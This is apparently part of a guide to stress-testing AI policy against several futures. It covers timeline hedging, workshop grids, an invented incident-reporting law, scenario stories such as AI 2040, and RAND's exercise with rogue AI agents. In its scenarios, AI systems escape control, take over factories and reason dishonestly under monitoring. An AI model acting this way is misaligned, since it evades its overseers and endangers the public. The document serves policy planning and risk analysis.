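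The choice could depend on this claim about transfer. The table for the imaginary institute gave short-timeline work a zero in the long case. If that zero were 0.1, a tenth of what the work achieves in the short case, its value would rise from 0.20 to 0.28, ahead of both other options. Any figure above about 0.06 would put it ahead. Work for long timelines would have to add 0.2 in the short case to reach 0.28.

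Forethought partly agrees, since work on short timelines builds a community of researchers who can later turn to other problems. But Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort based on AI arriving early would look silly if AI came late, and would make it harder to get attention for the more likely case. If short-timeline work lost 0.05 points in the long case for this reason, its value would fall to 0.16. Neither side has measured how much carries over, but researchers could check how much of the safety research done for one generation of AI systems is still used for later ones.

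The commenter is most sympathetic to the argument about improving the future once takeover is no longer a risk, but doubts that this should be a large share of the work or that long timelines give it more leverage.

Another common argument for starting with short timelines is that people can switch to long-timeline work later if short timelines turn out to be wrong. This holds for tasks that are quick once begun, but not for work whose stages have to follow one another, as Ord argued in an earlier paper on the timing of work against existential risk. A builder can't put up the tenth storey before the ninth, however many workers arrive in the final year, and deep research may be similar. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other he considered, and unsure how many years' head start it justified.

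In *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the project keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. At the commenter's even odds, it would keep about half. Ord thinks that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for timelines, because best options are often several times better than the runners-up. His examples are all successes, such as Giving What We Can, the charitable-giving group he and MacAskill launched in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. A fair estimate would also have to include movements that failed.

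### Splitting effort among specialised plans

The institute had only one unit of effort to allocate, but a whole field has many, and its best choice is often a mixture. Suppose the first unit of general work is worth 0.25, as before, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before it. Three units of general work are then worth about 0.44. One unit each of general, long-timeline and short-timeline work would be worth 0.69 in total, if their effects add up. The field should therefore include some short-timeline work, even though it was the worst choice for a lone institute.

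The share of effort each specialised plan should get depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, a field should divide its people in proportion to probability times leverage, where leverage is the gain from a given proportional increase in effort. The institute's figures give a ratio of 0.20 to 0.24, so about 45 per cent of the specialists would work on short timelines and 55 per cent on long ones. Cotton-Barratt suggests a portfolio of separate efforts rather than a single strategy that tries to handle both cases well.

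People in a field also differ in what they can do, so they may make opposite choices about which scenarios to plan for even if they agree on how likely each one is. Forethought's examples of work that needs time include outreach to high-school students, support for politicians starting out in state office, and building up AI safety research in China. A student who won't finish training until 2031 can have almost no influence on a 2027 scenario, even if the student is sure it will happen. A safety researcher already employed at a leading AI company has good reason to specialise in near-term scenarios, because that position may be lost if other companies or a government take the lead.

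Someone has to keep track of how the whole field divides its effort, however. If 100 researchers each calculate that long-timeline work is worth 0.24 and short-timeline work 0.20, and none of them looks at what the others are doing, all 100 will choose long timelines. The next researcher needs to know where the gaps are, but the evidence on that is poor. Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, but says the full portfolio is hard to know. Another commenter on his essay thinks they are not even hedging well, because they do too much research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue intended goals) and too little to slow AI down. A survey of where the field's staff and money go would be cheap and would settle more of this dispute than further guesses about leverage.

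Governments can also pursue several plans at once, each suited to a different future. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said they should hedge against early AI while building institutions and treaties that may take many years. But some plans are incompatible. A legislature can't both require a model to be tested before release and allow its release without testing. Plans can also undermine one another, as when one group's campaign for emergency powers uses up the trust that another group needs for a treaty. When plans conflict in either way, it makes more sense to look for one robust option and test it against the whole range of scenarios.

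### Futures chosen because the plan works in them

Planners who focus on the futures where their effort matters most have a good reason to ignore futures they can't affect, but they can also use it as an excuse to ignore futures in which their favourite plan fails. Suppose a team is developing a way to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning. The method adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if that reasoning is honest, and nothing if it isn't. The team decides that everyone is doomed if the reasoning is dishonest, so it may as well assume honesty.

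If there is a 10 per cent chance that the reasoning is honest, the method is worth 0.5 points on average. A different approach that adds 1 point in the other 90 per cent of cases is worth 0.9. The team missed it because they had assumed that if their method failed, nothing else would work. They had also stopped multiplying by the probability that their assumption was true, an error that grows with each added assumption. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being true, all three will hold one time in eight.

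Planners can do the same with dates. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as though it won't because experts also consider no eruption credible. The commenter who thinks the field is hedging badly similarly complains that researchers study problems other than alignment on the assumption that timelines are long, and that they almost never discuss in their reports how anyone would solve those problems if timelines were short.

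Planning for the futures where effort matters most can mean planning for unfavorable ones. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need and would put most effort into two that need little.

To guard against wishful planning, a team should estimate the leverage of the best action anyone could take in each future, not just that of its own plan. It should write down the probability of each assumption before working out what follows from it. It should also keep at least one future in which its plan fails among those it uses for stress tests, even if it decides not to work on that future. Otherwise the team can't learn from the test what to watch for, or when to hand its people and money to someone with a different plan.

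## Running a stress test in a workshop

Once drafters have a plan and a set of futures, the cheapest way to test one against the other is to put the people responsible for the plan in a room for about two hours. GO-Science publishes instructions, a timetable and a blank grid for doing this. GO-Science limits the session to 16 people because larger groups struggle to agree. They need not have written the scenarios, and it helps if some come from outside the policy team. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), a worksheet for facilitators, suggests this timetable, after half an hour of setting up:

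| Minutes | Stage |
|---|---|
| 5 | The facilitator explains the aim and the agenda |
| 20 | The facilitator presents the scenarios |
| 10 | The facilitator presents the policy options and checks that everyone understands them |
| 60 | Groups test every option in their scenario |
| 10 | Break |
| 30 | Groups report back, then everyone discusses the results |
| 10 | The facilitator picks out the options to take forward and the work still to do |

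The presentation covers how the scenarios were developed, what each world is like and what questions it raises for the policy. Each scenario has a one-page handout. Even so, presenting four scenarios in 20 minutes leaves at most five minutes for each, which is very little for someone new to them. UNDP's *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026) recommends sending the scenarios out at least a week ahead. The International Civil Society Centre's *Anticipating Futures*, a 2026 guide for charities and campaign groups, adds a separate session of about an hour in which participants write a diary entry or news report from inside a scenario.

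Ideally, four groups take one scenario each. Each group imagines living in its scenario, marks every option and prepares to explain its marks. With three options, groups have 20 minutes for each. Groups may also propose new options. The facilitator then copies the marks into a grid, with options down the side and scenarios across the top. The grid shows which options can go ahead, which to reject, and which to repair or keep as contingency plans.

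The Government Office for Science's blank grid, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses the marks "robust", "modify" and "will not work". The toolkit's instructions call the last one "redundant", which could mean something different. A scheme for reporting AI accidents would be redundant if accidents had stopped, and would not work if companies hid them. A redundant scheme wastes some money, while one that does not work leaves the public exposed, so a group should write down which it means.

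### The Environment Agency's workshop

England's Environment Agency had written a vision for the future of environmental monitoring, with "statements of intent" for four requirements that the vision depended on, such as real-time monitoring with networked sensors. According to its *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024), the agency wanted to know how well the statements would hold up in different futures, to help it decide which to prioritise. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) ran the two-hour workshop, as its *Demand for wireless connectivity* (2023) confirms.

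The scenarios came from the Government Office for Science's *Wireless 2030* (2023), a study of how much wireless connectivity public services would need. Its team listed 63 drivers of change and judged 26 to be the most critical and uncertain. They used these to build two axes, one for how far the technology advances and one for how willing people and organisations are to rely on it, which together gave four scenarios. The team also estimated how much data environmental monitoring in towns would require in each scenario.

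| Scenario | The United Kingdom in 2030 | Urban monitoring (terabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Progress | 4G coverage has grown, but people have stopped taking up new technology | 2.9 |
| Unmet Promises | People want advanced services that the network cannot deliver | 4.3 |
| Us and Them | Good connections go to those with money and digital skills | 8.6 |
| Seamless Citizen | Advanced networks reach the whole country and most people embrace them | 11 |

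Rural monitoring needs roughly a millionth as much data in every scenario, so a river sensor in the countryside needs a signal much more than it needs a fast network. In Us and Them, some rural residents refuse to have new equipment near their land. The sensors could fail there even though the country's best networks are excellent.

The workshop had 21 participants from the Agency, the environment department (Defra) and other government bodies. They split into four groups, each with a facilitator and a note-taker, and each group took two statements and two scenarios. For every pairing, the group listed what would help, what would get in the way, what success might look like and what events might force a change. It then judged how likely the statement was to succeed and coloured it green for robust, yellow for modify or red for redundant. Participants also suggested ways to remove the obstacles.

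The Agency has published its method but not the ratings for its real intent statements. In its example grid, "Intent Statement A" is robust in every scenario except Us and Them, where it needs modifying. Statement B is robust in Slow Progress, needs modifying in Unmet Promises and is redundant in the other two. After the workshop, the Agency sorted the real statements by whether they were robust in each scenario and set priorities for implementing or modifying them. It calls the exercise a success but gives no example of a statement that rose in priority or was reworded, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan improved.

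Borrowing the scenarios saved months of work, but they were about wireless demand. Neither axis covers a run of severe floods or a cut in the Agency's budget, either of which could disrupt a monitoring plan as badly as a poor network.

### Where the guides differ

*Module 6*, a facilitator's guide from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight body, tests the assumptions behind a policy rather than the policy itself.

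| | GO-Science | UNDP | International Civil Society Centre | Policy Horizons Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants test | Policy options | A whole programme | 5–15 parts of a strategy | Assumptions |
| What they produce | Robust, modify or will not work | A list of risks | +, / or − | Credible, uncertain or vulnerable |
| Who judges each scenario | One group | Two groups | Every group | One group |
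| Length | 2 h 25 min | 3 h 30 min | 2 h to 2 h 30 min | 3 h 45 min |

Testing a whole programme makes it easier to see how its parts depend on one another. In UNDP's fictional example, a youth employment programme struggles even in a thriving high-technology future, because its training falls behind the technology and it relies too heavily on private partners. But planners can't tell from a verdict on the whole programme which parts to keep, so the International Civil Society Centre has organisations split a strategy into its main goals and score each one. At two to three minutes per goal, scoring the upper limit of 15 goals would take 30 to 45 minutes per scenario, but the Centre's timetable allows only 15 to 20 minutes for most scenarios.

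The Canadian guide assumes that participants have built their own scenarios, but all the others allow ready-made ones. The International Civil Society Centre explains how to adapt them. For example, a Kenyan organisation with a strategy for 2030 could take East African scenarios for 2040, work out how much of each would have happened by 2030, and add any missing local factors. The Centre also strongly recommends including at least one disruptive future, because participants tend to imagine gradual change. Ready-made scenarios for AI policy may also be out of date.

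The choice between discussion and scoring affects what the team does next. UNDP holds a second workshop to rate each risk's impact and the organisation's influence over it as high, moderate or low. The team tries to prevent serious risks that it can influence. For those it can't, such as a global recession, it watches for warning signs and prepares a contingency plan.

Scores are quicker to compare, but they can hide important differences. In the Centre's system, a plus means that part of the strategy is still relevant and effective, and a minus means that it no longer is. A slash can mean that the part is partly effective, relevant but ineffective, or effective but irrelevant, or that the group's vote was tied. Parts with mostly pluses go on a "keep" list, so one that works in three futures and fails completely in the fourth would probably stay. That may suit a charity, but it is a poor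 rule for an AI safety law if the fourth future is the catastrophe. The Centre tells groups preparing for several futures to use the worst case as a final test and leave out anything that fails it. Applied strictly, however, that test would discard a measure that does a lot of good in the other three.

The Canadian guide's "uncertain" mark would be a useful addition to the British grid, because planners could see where a group needed more information, whereas a British group would have to guess. The guide's advice on repairing vulnerable assumptions is riskier. Policy Horizons Canada has participants rewrite them in terms general enough to hold in every scenario. "Dangerous abilities need a large training run" could become "dangerous abilities need resources of some kind", which is true in every scenario but too vague to help anyone write a law.

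### An invented example: reporting AI incidents

Suppose a government wants a national scheme for reporting serious AI incidents. An incident is serious if it kills someone, costs more than £10 million or leaves an AI system outside its developer's control. The scheme is acceptable if the regulator hears of most serious incidents within a week and its 30 staff can handle the reports. The government, the options and the marks below are invented.

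DPMC advises that options should be developed enough to test, so the drafters have a clause for each:

- **Voluntary reports.** Anyone may report an incident in confidence, without penalty.
- **Developer duty.** The developer of an AI system that causes a serious incident must report it within 72 hours of establishing the cause.
- **Operator duty.** An organisation that uses an AI system in its work must report a serious incident within 72 hours of noticing the harm.

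They choose four scenarios. In *Few providers*, four companies run nearly all AI systems on their own servers and can see how customers use them. In *Open models*, thousands of organisations download models and run altered copies. In *Busy agents*, AI systems from many companies trade and negotiate with one another, and accidents usually involve several of them. In *Secret projects*, governments treat the leading models as military assets, and the worst incidents happen inside developers' laboratories.

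"Robust" means the clause meets the standard as drafted, "modify" means changing it could be enough, and "will not work" means the country would need a different scheme.

| | Few providers | Open models | Busy agents | Secret projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | **Modify.** If two companies stay silent, half the incidents may go unreported. Make reporting a condition of government contracts. | **Will not work.** Most organisations have never heard of the scheme and lose nothing by ignoring it. | **Will not work.** Each company leaves it to the others to report. | **Modify.** Staff risk prosecution for revealing secrets. Let them report to an official with security clearance. |
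| Developer duty | **Robust.** The four companies see nearly every incident and can trace its cause quickly. | **Will not work.** Developers do not know what happens to copies that other people run. | **Modify.** No developer can establish the cause alone, so the 72 hours never start. | **Modify.** Secrecy rules block the reports. Give some of the regulator's staff clearance to read them. |
| Operator duty | **Modify.** Operators see the harm but not whether AI caused it. Give them access to the providers' records. | **Robust.** The organisation running the copy has to report. | **Modify.** Each operator sees only part of the incident. Have the regulator combine the reports. | **Will not work.** The incident happens before any outside organisation uses the system. |

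The developer duty's mark in *Busy agents* comes from a few words in the clause. Imagine that systems from six companies bid against one another for electricity and cause a fatal power cut. Each company investigates, suspects the other five and reports nothing for months, without breaking the law. The drafters rewrite the clause:

*A developer whose AI system took part in a serious incident must report it within 72 hours of learning of the harm, whether or not the developer knows the cause.*

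The drafters then test the new wording. The regulator now hears about the power cut in time, but it gets six reports and may count them as six incidents. So the drafters add a sentence requiring all reports of one incident to carry a shared reference number, and change the mark to robust. The clause still does not work in *Open models*, because a developer that never learns of the harm cannot report it.

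The International Civil Society Centre provides a log for changes like this, with columns for the old wording, the new wording, the reason and any open questions. One open question here is whether a system "took part" if it only passed on a message.

The developer and operator duties fail in different scenarios, so a group might propose a law with both. This fourth option would need its own row. A company that runs the models it trains might have to report everything twice, and 30 staff might not keep up. GO-Science calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and expects a complex policy to need several rounds.

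### Severity, likelihood and second opinions

Before the redraft, the developer and operator duties had the same tally of one "robust", two "modify" and one "will not work". A minister who saw only the grid might think them equally good. But the operator duty fails in *Secret projects*, where the regulator might never hear that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, while the developer duty fails in *Open models*, where the regulator might miss hundreds of separate frauds and medical errors. Both failures get the same mark, although the first could involve a catastrophe and the second many smaller harms. UNDP's impact ratings would help a little, but they have only three grades, which is too few to distinguish a very bad outcome from an irreversible one.

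The tally also ignores how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks *Open models* is much more likely than *Secret projects* has a reason to prefer the operator duty. The International Civil Society Centre tells facilitators to stop participants from debating which scenario is most likely and to treat them all as equally plausible. That is sensible during the test, but participants who then choose the option with the most robust marks give every scenario equal weight without deciding to. Weighing likelihood and severity properly takes numbers, which participants seldom have in a two-hour workshop.

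Another group might also fill in the grid differently. The operator duty is robust in *Open models* only if most of the people running altered copies obey the law. A group with a police officer in it might point out that criminals won't report themselves, and mark the clause "modify" or worse. In the Environment Agency's workshop, four groups each judged four pairings, 16 in all. If there was one statement for each of the four requirements, that was just enough to fill the grid once, so each pairing was judged by only one group.

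UNDP gives each scenario to two groups but adds their risks to a single list, which makes disagreements between the groups easy to miss. The International Civil Society Centre's arrangement shows disagreements better because every group scores every scenario separately before they compare results. Facilitators should keep the separate grids as well as the combined one. Groups from the same organisation may still share the same blind spots, and DPMC warns of confirmation bias among participants. A simple check is to give the same handouts to a group from elsewhere and count how many marks match. If only five of the 12 marks in the incident-reporting grid matched, the drafters would need to settle the other seven before using any of those seven to choose a clause.

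## Testing a plan by writing it out as a story or playing it as a game

A workshop group can mark a proposal "robust" without working out how anyone would get from the present to the good result. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project wants people who propose AI policies to write out those steps. The proposer describes a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better, asking after each event what would happen next. If the story reaches its good ending only through an unexplained leap, the proposal probably depends on one too. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many futures, scenario scrutiny checks one plan in detail.

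The writer also has to ask whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, countries that would be racing each other without an AI safety treaty are probably looking for ways out of it, so a story in which they simply comply omits those attempts. People do sometimes act against their own interests, through ignorance or failure to coordinate, but then the writer should explain why.

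### What the stories expose

The AI Futures Project adds a US strict liability law to the AI 2027 scenario. The law makes AI developers pay for harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do its AI research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep going and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and lose its lead. Liability may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma.

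The example is a slightly unfair test of liability, because the story begins with Agent-4 already running. If Congress had passed the law a year earlier, OpenBrain might have spent more on safety before building the system, and a writer who follows incentives should start the story at that point. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and it won't expect anyone to sue after an AI takeover, so the law would probably still be a weak deterrent against the worst outcome.

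Supporters of liability could also reply that they worry about a different future, in which criminals misuse AI and the courts still work, or that liability is only one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It suggests testing a small measure by adding it to the default story and, if nothing changes, looking for a story in which the measure matters. The proposer should then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to change the default to produce it.

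Other plans stop too early. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning. China might start a crash programme and catch up within a year. Meanwhile, the United States could sabotage Chinese AI projects, seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and bomb any country that breaks it, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth. Some of these choices risk war and others let China catch up, so two people who both want to "win the race" may want opposite policies.

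Writing a story can also show that a proposal has no content yet. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to describe it, that they have not decided who would vote on what. Retraining schemes have a different problem, which is that they rely on a bad analogy with earlier automation. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new jobs, but AGI could do many of the new jobs as well.

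The best evidence for the method is a single case, reported by its inventors, who also promote it. In the draft of their own plan, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had built a superhuman coder. The inventors then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and say this also changed their policy priorities in the real world. Dewar's list of load-bearing assumptions might have turned up the same gap, but a story also puts dates on events, which shows that work on technology that takes a year or two to develop must begin well before the pause.

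### AI 2040, a plan in the form of a scenario

The finished scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) from 2030 to 2040. Supplements cover details such as verification and alignment research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of *AI 2040*, the writers had America make only good choices, while every other country follows its incentives and tries to thwart America when that benefits it. China therefore needs a reason to agree, and the writers' reason is that it fears the same dangers and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

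This arrangement tests the plan against foreign resistance but not against American failure to carry it out. One objection thezvi collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that the scenario confuses realistic prediction with aspiration. A reader can partly separate the two by treating America's decisions as the proposal and everything else as the forecast.

One of the plan's four principles shows how asking what happens next can improve a proposal. The other three are to slow AI research, publish nearly all of it, and let more companies and countries catch up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said that if a deal built on those three collapsed, the race would restart and go even faster than before, because the world would have kept making chips and would have perhaps ten or a hundred times the computing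 power.

The writers therefore added reversibility, which means that the data centres built under the deal are destroyed if it fails. Hamamoto (2026) describes how this would work in *What Is AI 2040?*. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, leaving each country's data centres exposed to the other's military. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres to stop the other from seizing them. This fix also needs to be tested, starting with why Canada and Mongolia would agree to it.

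*AI 2040* also sketches other courses that America could take in 2029. The table uses Hamamoto's summary of a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers. The middle columns give Lifland's estimates if America attempts each plan from early 2029, and the last column gives the range of five writers' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of happening |
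|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

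Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The writers think Plan S might be even better than Plan A, though they expect a halt to break down eventually. One of the AI Futures Project writers said in a discussion of the scenario that the shorter stories were less detailed and deliberately open-ended.

In a stress test, these would be options rather than scenarios, because they all start from the same world, in which AI research would become fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervened. *AI 2040* would therefore fill one column of a workshop grid. The group's earlier story, *AI 2027*, used 2027 as the date instead, but it did not test Plan A.

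In the plan, the United States proposes the deal in 2029, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On that estimate, the plan's main step has about an even chance of coming too late. The group's November forecast is even earlier.

Kokotajlo also told Lawfare in August that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, because China is more likely to join a system that already works. Slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese developers build heavily on American progress. He made this large change within a month of publishing a story that took a year to write, which suggests that publication and criticism are an important part of the method.

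### Objections to relying on a story

A story has to follow one path and can't easily include probabilities, such as a 38 per cent chance that the United States nationalises AI, so readers can't tell which events the writer is sure of or which details the plan depends on. The AI Futures Project recommends footnotes and supplements, but these did not prevent the problem in *AI 2040*. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute attacked its forecast of 50 per cent economic growth in one year, although the writers had already said they were unsure of their economic figures. Slower growth would shrink the plan's promised payments to citizens, but inspectors could still count chips.

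Being specific may also make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The AI Futures Project replies that abstract arguments leave more confusion in place, and that outside reviewers can find what remains. Outside reviewers can't settle everything, though. After working through the same scenario, Kokotajlo and lead writer Thomas Larsen still disagreed with their co-author Ryan Greenblatt about how hard it is to make AI safe. They put the chance of AI takeover under Plan C at about 70 per cent, while he put it at about 20 per cent.

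The AI Futures Project considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk. People rate an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, so a writer who has described one future in detail may plan for that future alone. The group's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and to favour robust policies. But *AI 2040* took most of the group's time for a year, so most organisations couldn't write several scenarios like it. The group says a one-page story is better than none. Ten one-page stories about the same plan would probably reduce anchoring more than a second long one.

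Some readers object to the assumption that actors follow their incentives. One says that tariffs and export controls under Donald Trump seem to come from ego or whim, and that if Xi Jinping insulted him on television, American policy would change even though neither country's interests had. A reader of *AI 2040* argues that American voters might elect the candidate with the simplest answer, such as seizing the unpopular AI companies. Plan B does merge the companies' work into one project under the president, but because of rivalry with China rather than public anger. The essay allows irrational behaviour if the writer explains it, but the writer has to think of such cases first. A planner could add a branch in which an angry leader walks out of the talks, and check whether the plan still works.

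A convincing story does not show that a policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares such a story to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which lets a client reject unrealistic designs but doesn't oblige anyone to hire the firm. Kokotajlo similarly offers Plan A as a minimum that rival proposals should beat. According to the website Algorism, the scenario's postscript includes a request that critics compare it with real alternatives rather than a fantasy in which nobody makes hard choices.

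### Playing a crisis at RAND

In a role-play exercise, the players decide some of the story instead of the writer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency", part of a series called Day After AGI. The exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

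In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss their options and recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

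The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had done it.

| Suspected attacker | Response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

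If the president mobilised against China in the first week, the United States would have to ask China for urgent help in the second, and these responses are incompatible. Players in all four runs therefore wanted the US government to get better at tracing AI attacks.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, which RAND calls "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The label doesn't fit some of them, because the players did not know how much economic and social damage their emergency measures would do, and a government might well regret cutting off a data centre that hospitals relied on.

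All the players in RAND's exercise were on the same side, and China and the rogue AI followed a script. So the exercise couldn't show how a rival would exploit an American plan. The AI Futures Project runs a game in which each player pursues the goals of a different actor, and says this produces stories that are roughly in equilibrium.

Intelligence Rising, an older game, also has players lead rival governments and AI companies. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published lessons from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In the games, races between players were destabilising, and cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. These patterns are useful prompts for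 a planner, but they partly reflect the designers' rules.

### Finding gaps and testing a fixed policy

The four RAND runs were useful for finding things the government lacks. Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, and doubted that the government could. They also wanted a channel to Beijing set up in advance, and backups for critical infrastructure. Players in only one run pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate a response.

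The list of gaps depends on who played. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former government officials. One run included only one official among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so differences between the groups may have more than one cause.

The runs did not test a fixed policy. Players said they needed to trace the attack quickly, but no run tested whether being able to do so would improve their decisions. RAND plans to test this in later runs, and may also give players a ready-made response plan to criticise.

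To turn the game into a stress test, the designers would have to write the policy and define what counts as failure beforehand, then have several groups play the same scenario with the policy and several without it. For example, the policy might require the president to call Beijing within six hours of any major attack whose source is unknown. It would fail if most groups refused to make the call, or made it and revealed something that would help China if China were the attacker. A group that suspects China may ignore the rule, a weakness its drafters could easily miss when reading it.

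## Calculating which options are robust

Two clauses tied in the workshop grid for incident reporting. Numerical scores can break such a tie, but the winner depends on how the drafters combine the scores. Suppose the drafters of the AI safety law score three options from 0 to 100 in each of four scenarios, counting both safety and cost. The figures are invented.

| Option | Training runs keep growing | Progress stalls | Gains come after training | Small firms copy leading models |
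|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed computation threshold | 90 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| B: duties tied to measured abilities | 30 | 10 | 95 | 85 |
| C: threshold the regulator moves every year | 60 | 25 | 60 | 50 |

B scores only 10 if progress stalls, because firms pay for elaborate tests that find nothing. C is mediocre in every scenario, because the regulator moves the threshold in the right direction but does so late.

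Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score of option *a* in scenario *s*, and *n* the number of scenarios. Analysts commonly use four rules:

- **Maximin** takes the option with the highest worst score: maxₐ minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*).
- **Minimax regret** takes the option with the smallest worst regret. Regret is the gap, in one scenario, between an option's score and the best option's score: *r*(*a*, *s*) = max_b *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*). The rule is then minₐ maxₛ *r*(*a*, *s*).
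- **The equal-weight average** takes the option with the highest mean score: maxₐ (1/*n*) Σₛ *u*(*a*, *s*).
- **Satisficing** takes the option that is good enough most often. The drafters set a threshold *t* and count the scenarios in which *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *t*.

| Measure | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 30 | 10 | 25 | A |
| Largest regret | 55 | 60 | 35 | C |
| Average score | 50 | 55 | 48.75 | B |
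| Scenarios scoring at least 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Scenarios scoring at least 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Scenarios scoring at least 80 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Each option scores highest in two scenarios. C has the lowest average, but it is never more than 35 points behind the best option, whereas A and B are each at least 55 points behind in at least one scenario.

Maximin compares only the options' worst scores, so it ranks an option that scores 31 in all four scenarios above one that scores 90 in three and 30 in the fourth. A variant named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores. On these figures, A wins unless the best score gets more than 80 per cent of the weight, in which case B wins.

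The average depends on how the drafters divided the future into scenarios. If they split the first scenario into two nearly identical versions, A's average rises to 58 and B's falls to 50, so A wins even though nobody has learned anything new. Satisficing counts can shift in the same way. Maximin and minimax regret don't change, because a duplicate scenario leaves the worst case the same.

Satisficing also ignores how badly an option fails. At a threshold of 50, a score of 49 counts the same as a score of zero. But unlike regret and averages, which need numerical scores, satisficing works with a workshop grid, where the marks have an order but no distances between them.

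### An unwanted option that changes the winner

Suppose someone adds option D, a voluntary code that scores 20, 95, 10 and 10. It costs almost nothing, so it is excellent if progress stalls, but it is close to useless otherwise. Only satisficing chooses D, and only at very high thresholds.

But adding D changes the result under minimax regret. D raises the best score in the stalled future from 40 to 95, so C's regret there rises from 15 to 70. A's regret there rises from 0 to 55, but its largest regret was already 55 and stays the same. The worst regrets are now 55 for A, 85 for B, 70 for C and 85 for D, so the winner moves from C to A even though neither option's scores have changed.

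Adding D is a poor reason to reverse the order of A and C. A defender of minimax regret could say that D shows a much better result was possible if progress stalled, but that is only a fair reason to feel worse about both A and C. Allowing the reversal also lets anyone who favours A make it win by padding the list. The drafters should therefore agree on the list of options before scoring, and check whether removing an option that nobody would adopt changes the winner.

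The other three rules compare A, B and C without reference to D, as does the drafters' original definition of "robust", but that definition leaves the threshold open. With a threshold of 30, A is acceptable in all four scenarios. With a threshold of 50, A is acceptable in one and C in three. A minister who is told that an option is robust learns very little without also knowing the rule, the threshold, the scenarios and, if the rule uses regret, the rival options. An option that wins under several rules has a much stronger claim to being robust than one that wins only under the rule its sponsor picked.

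### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Four scenarios can easily miss the future in which a plan fails, so RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM) tests each option in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Analysts have used it most visibly in water planning, but an early study by Lempert and his RAND colleague David Robalino shows the steps well. They asked whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidise clean technology.

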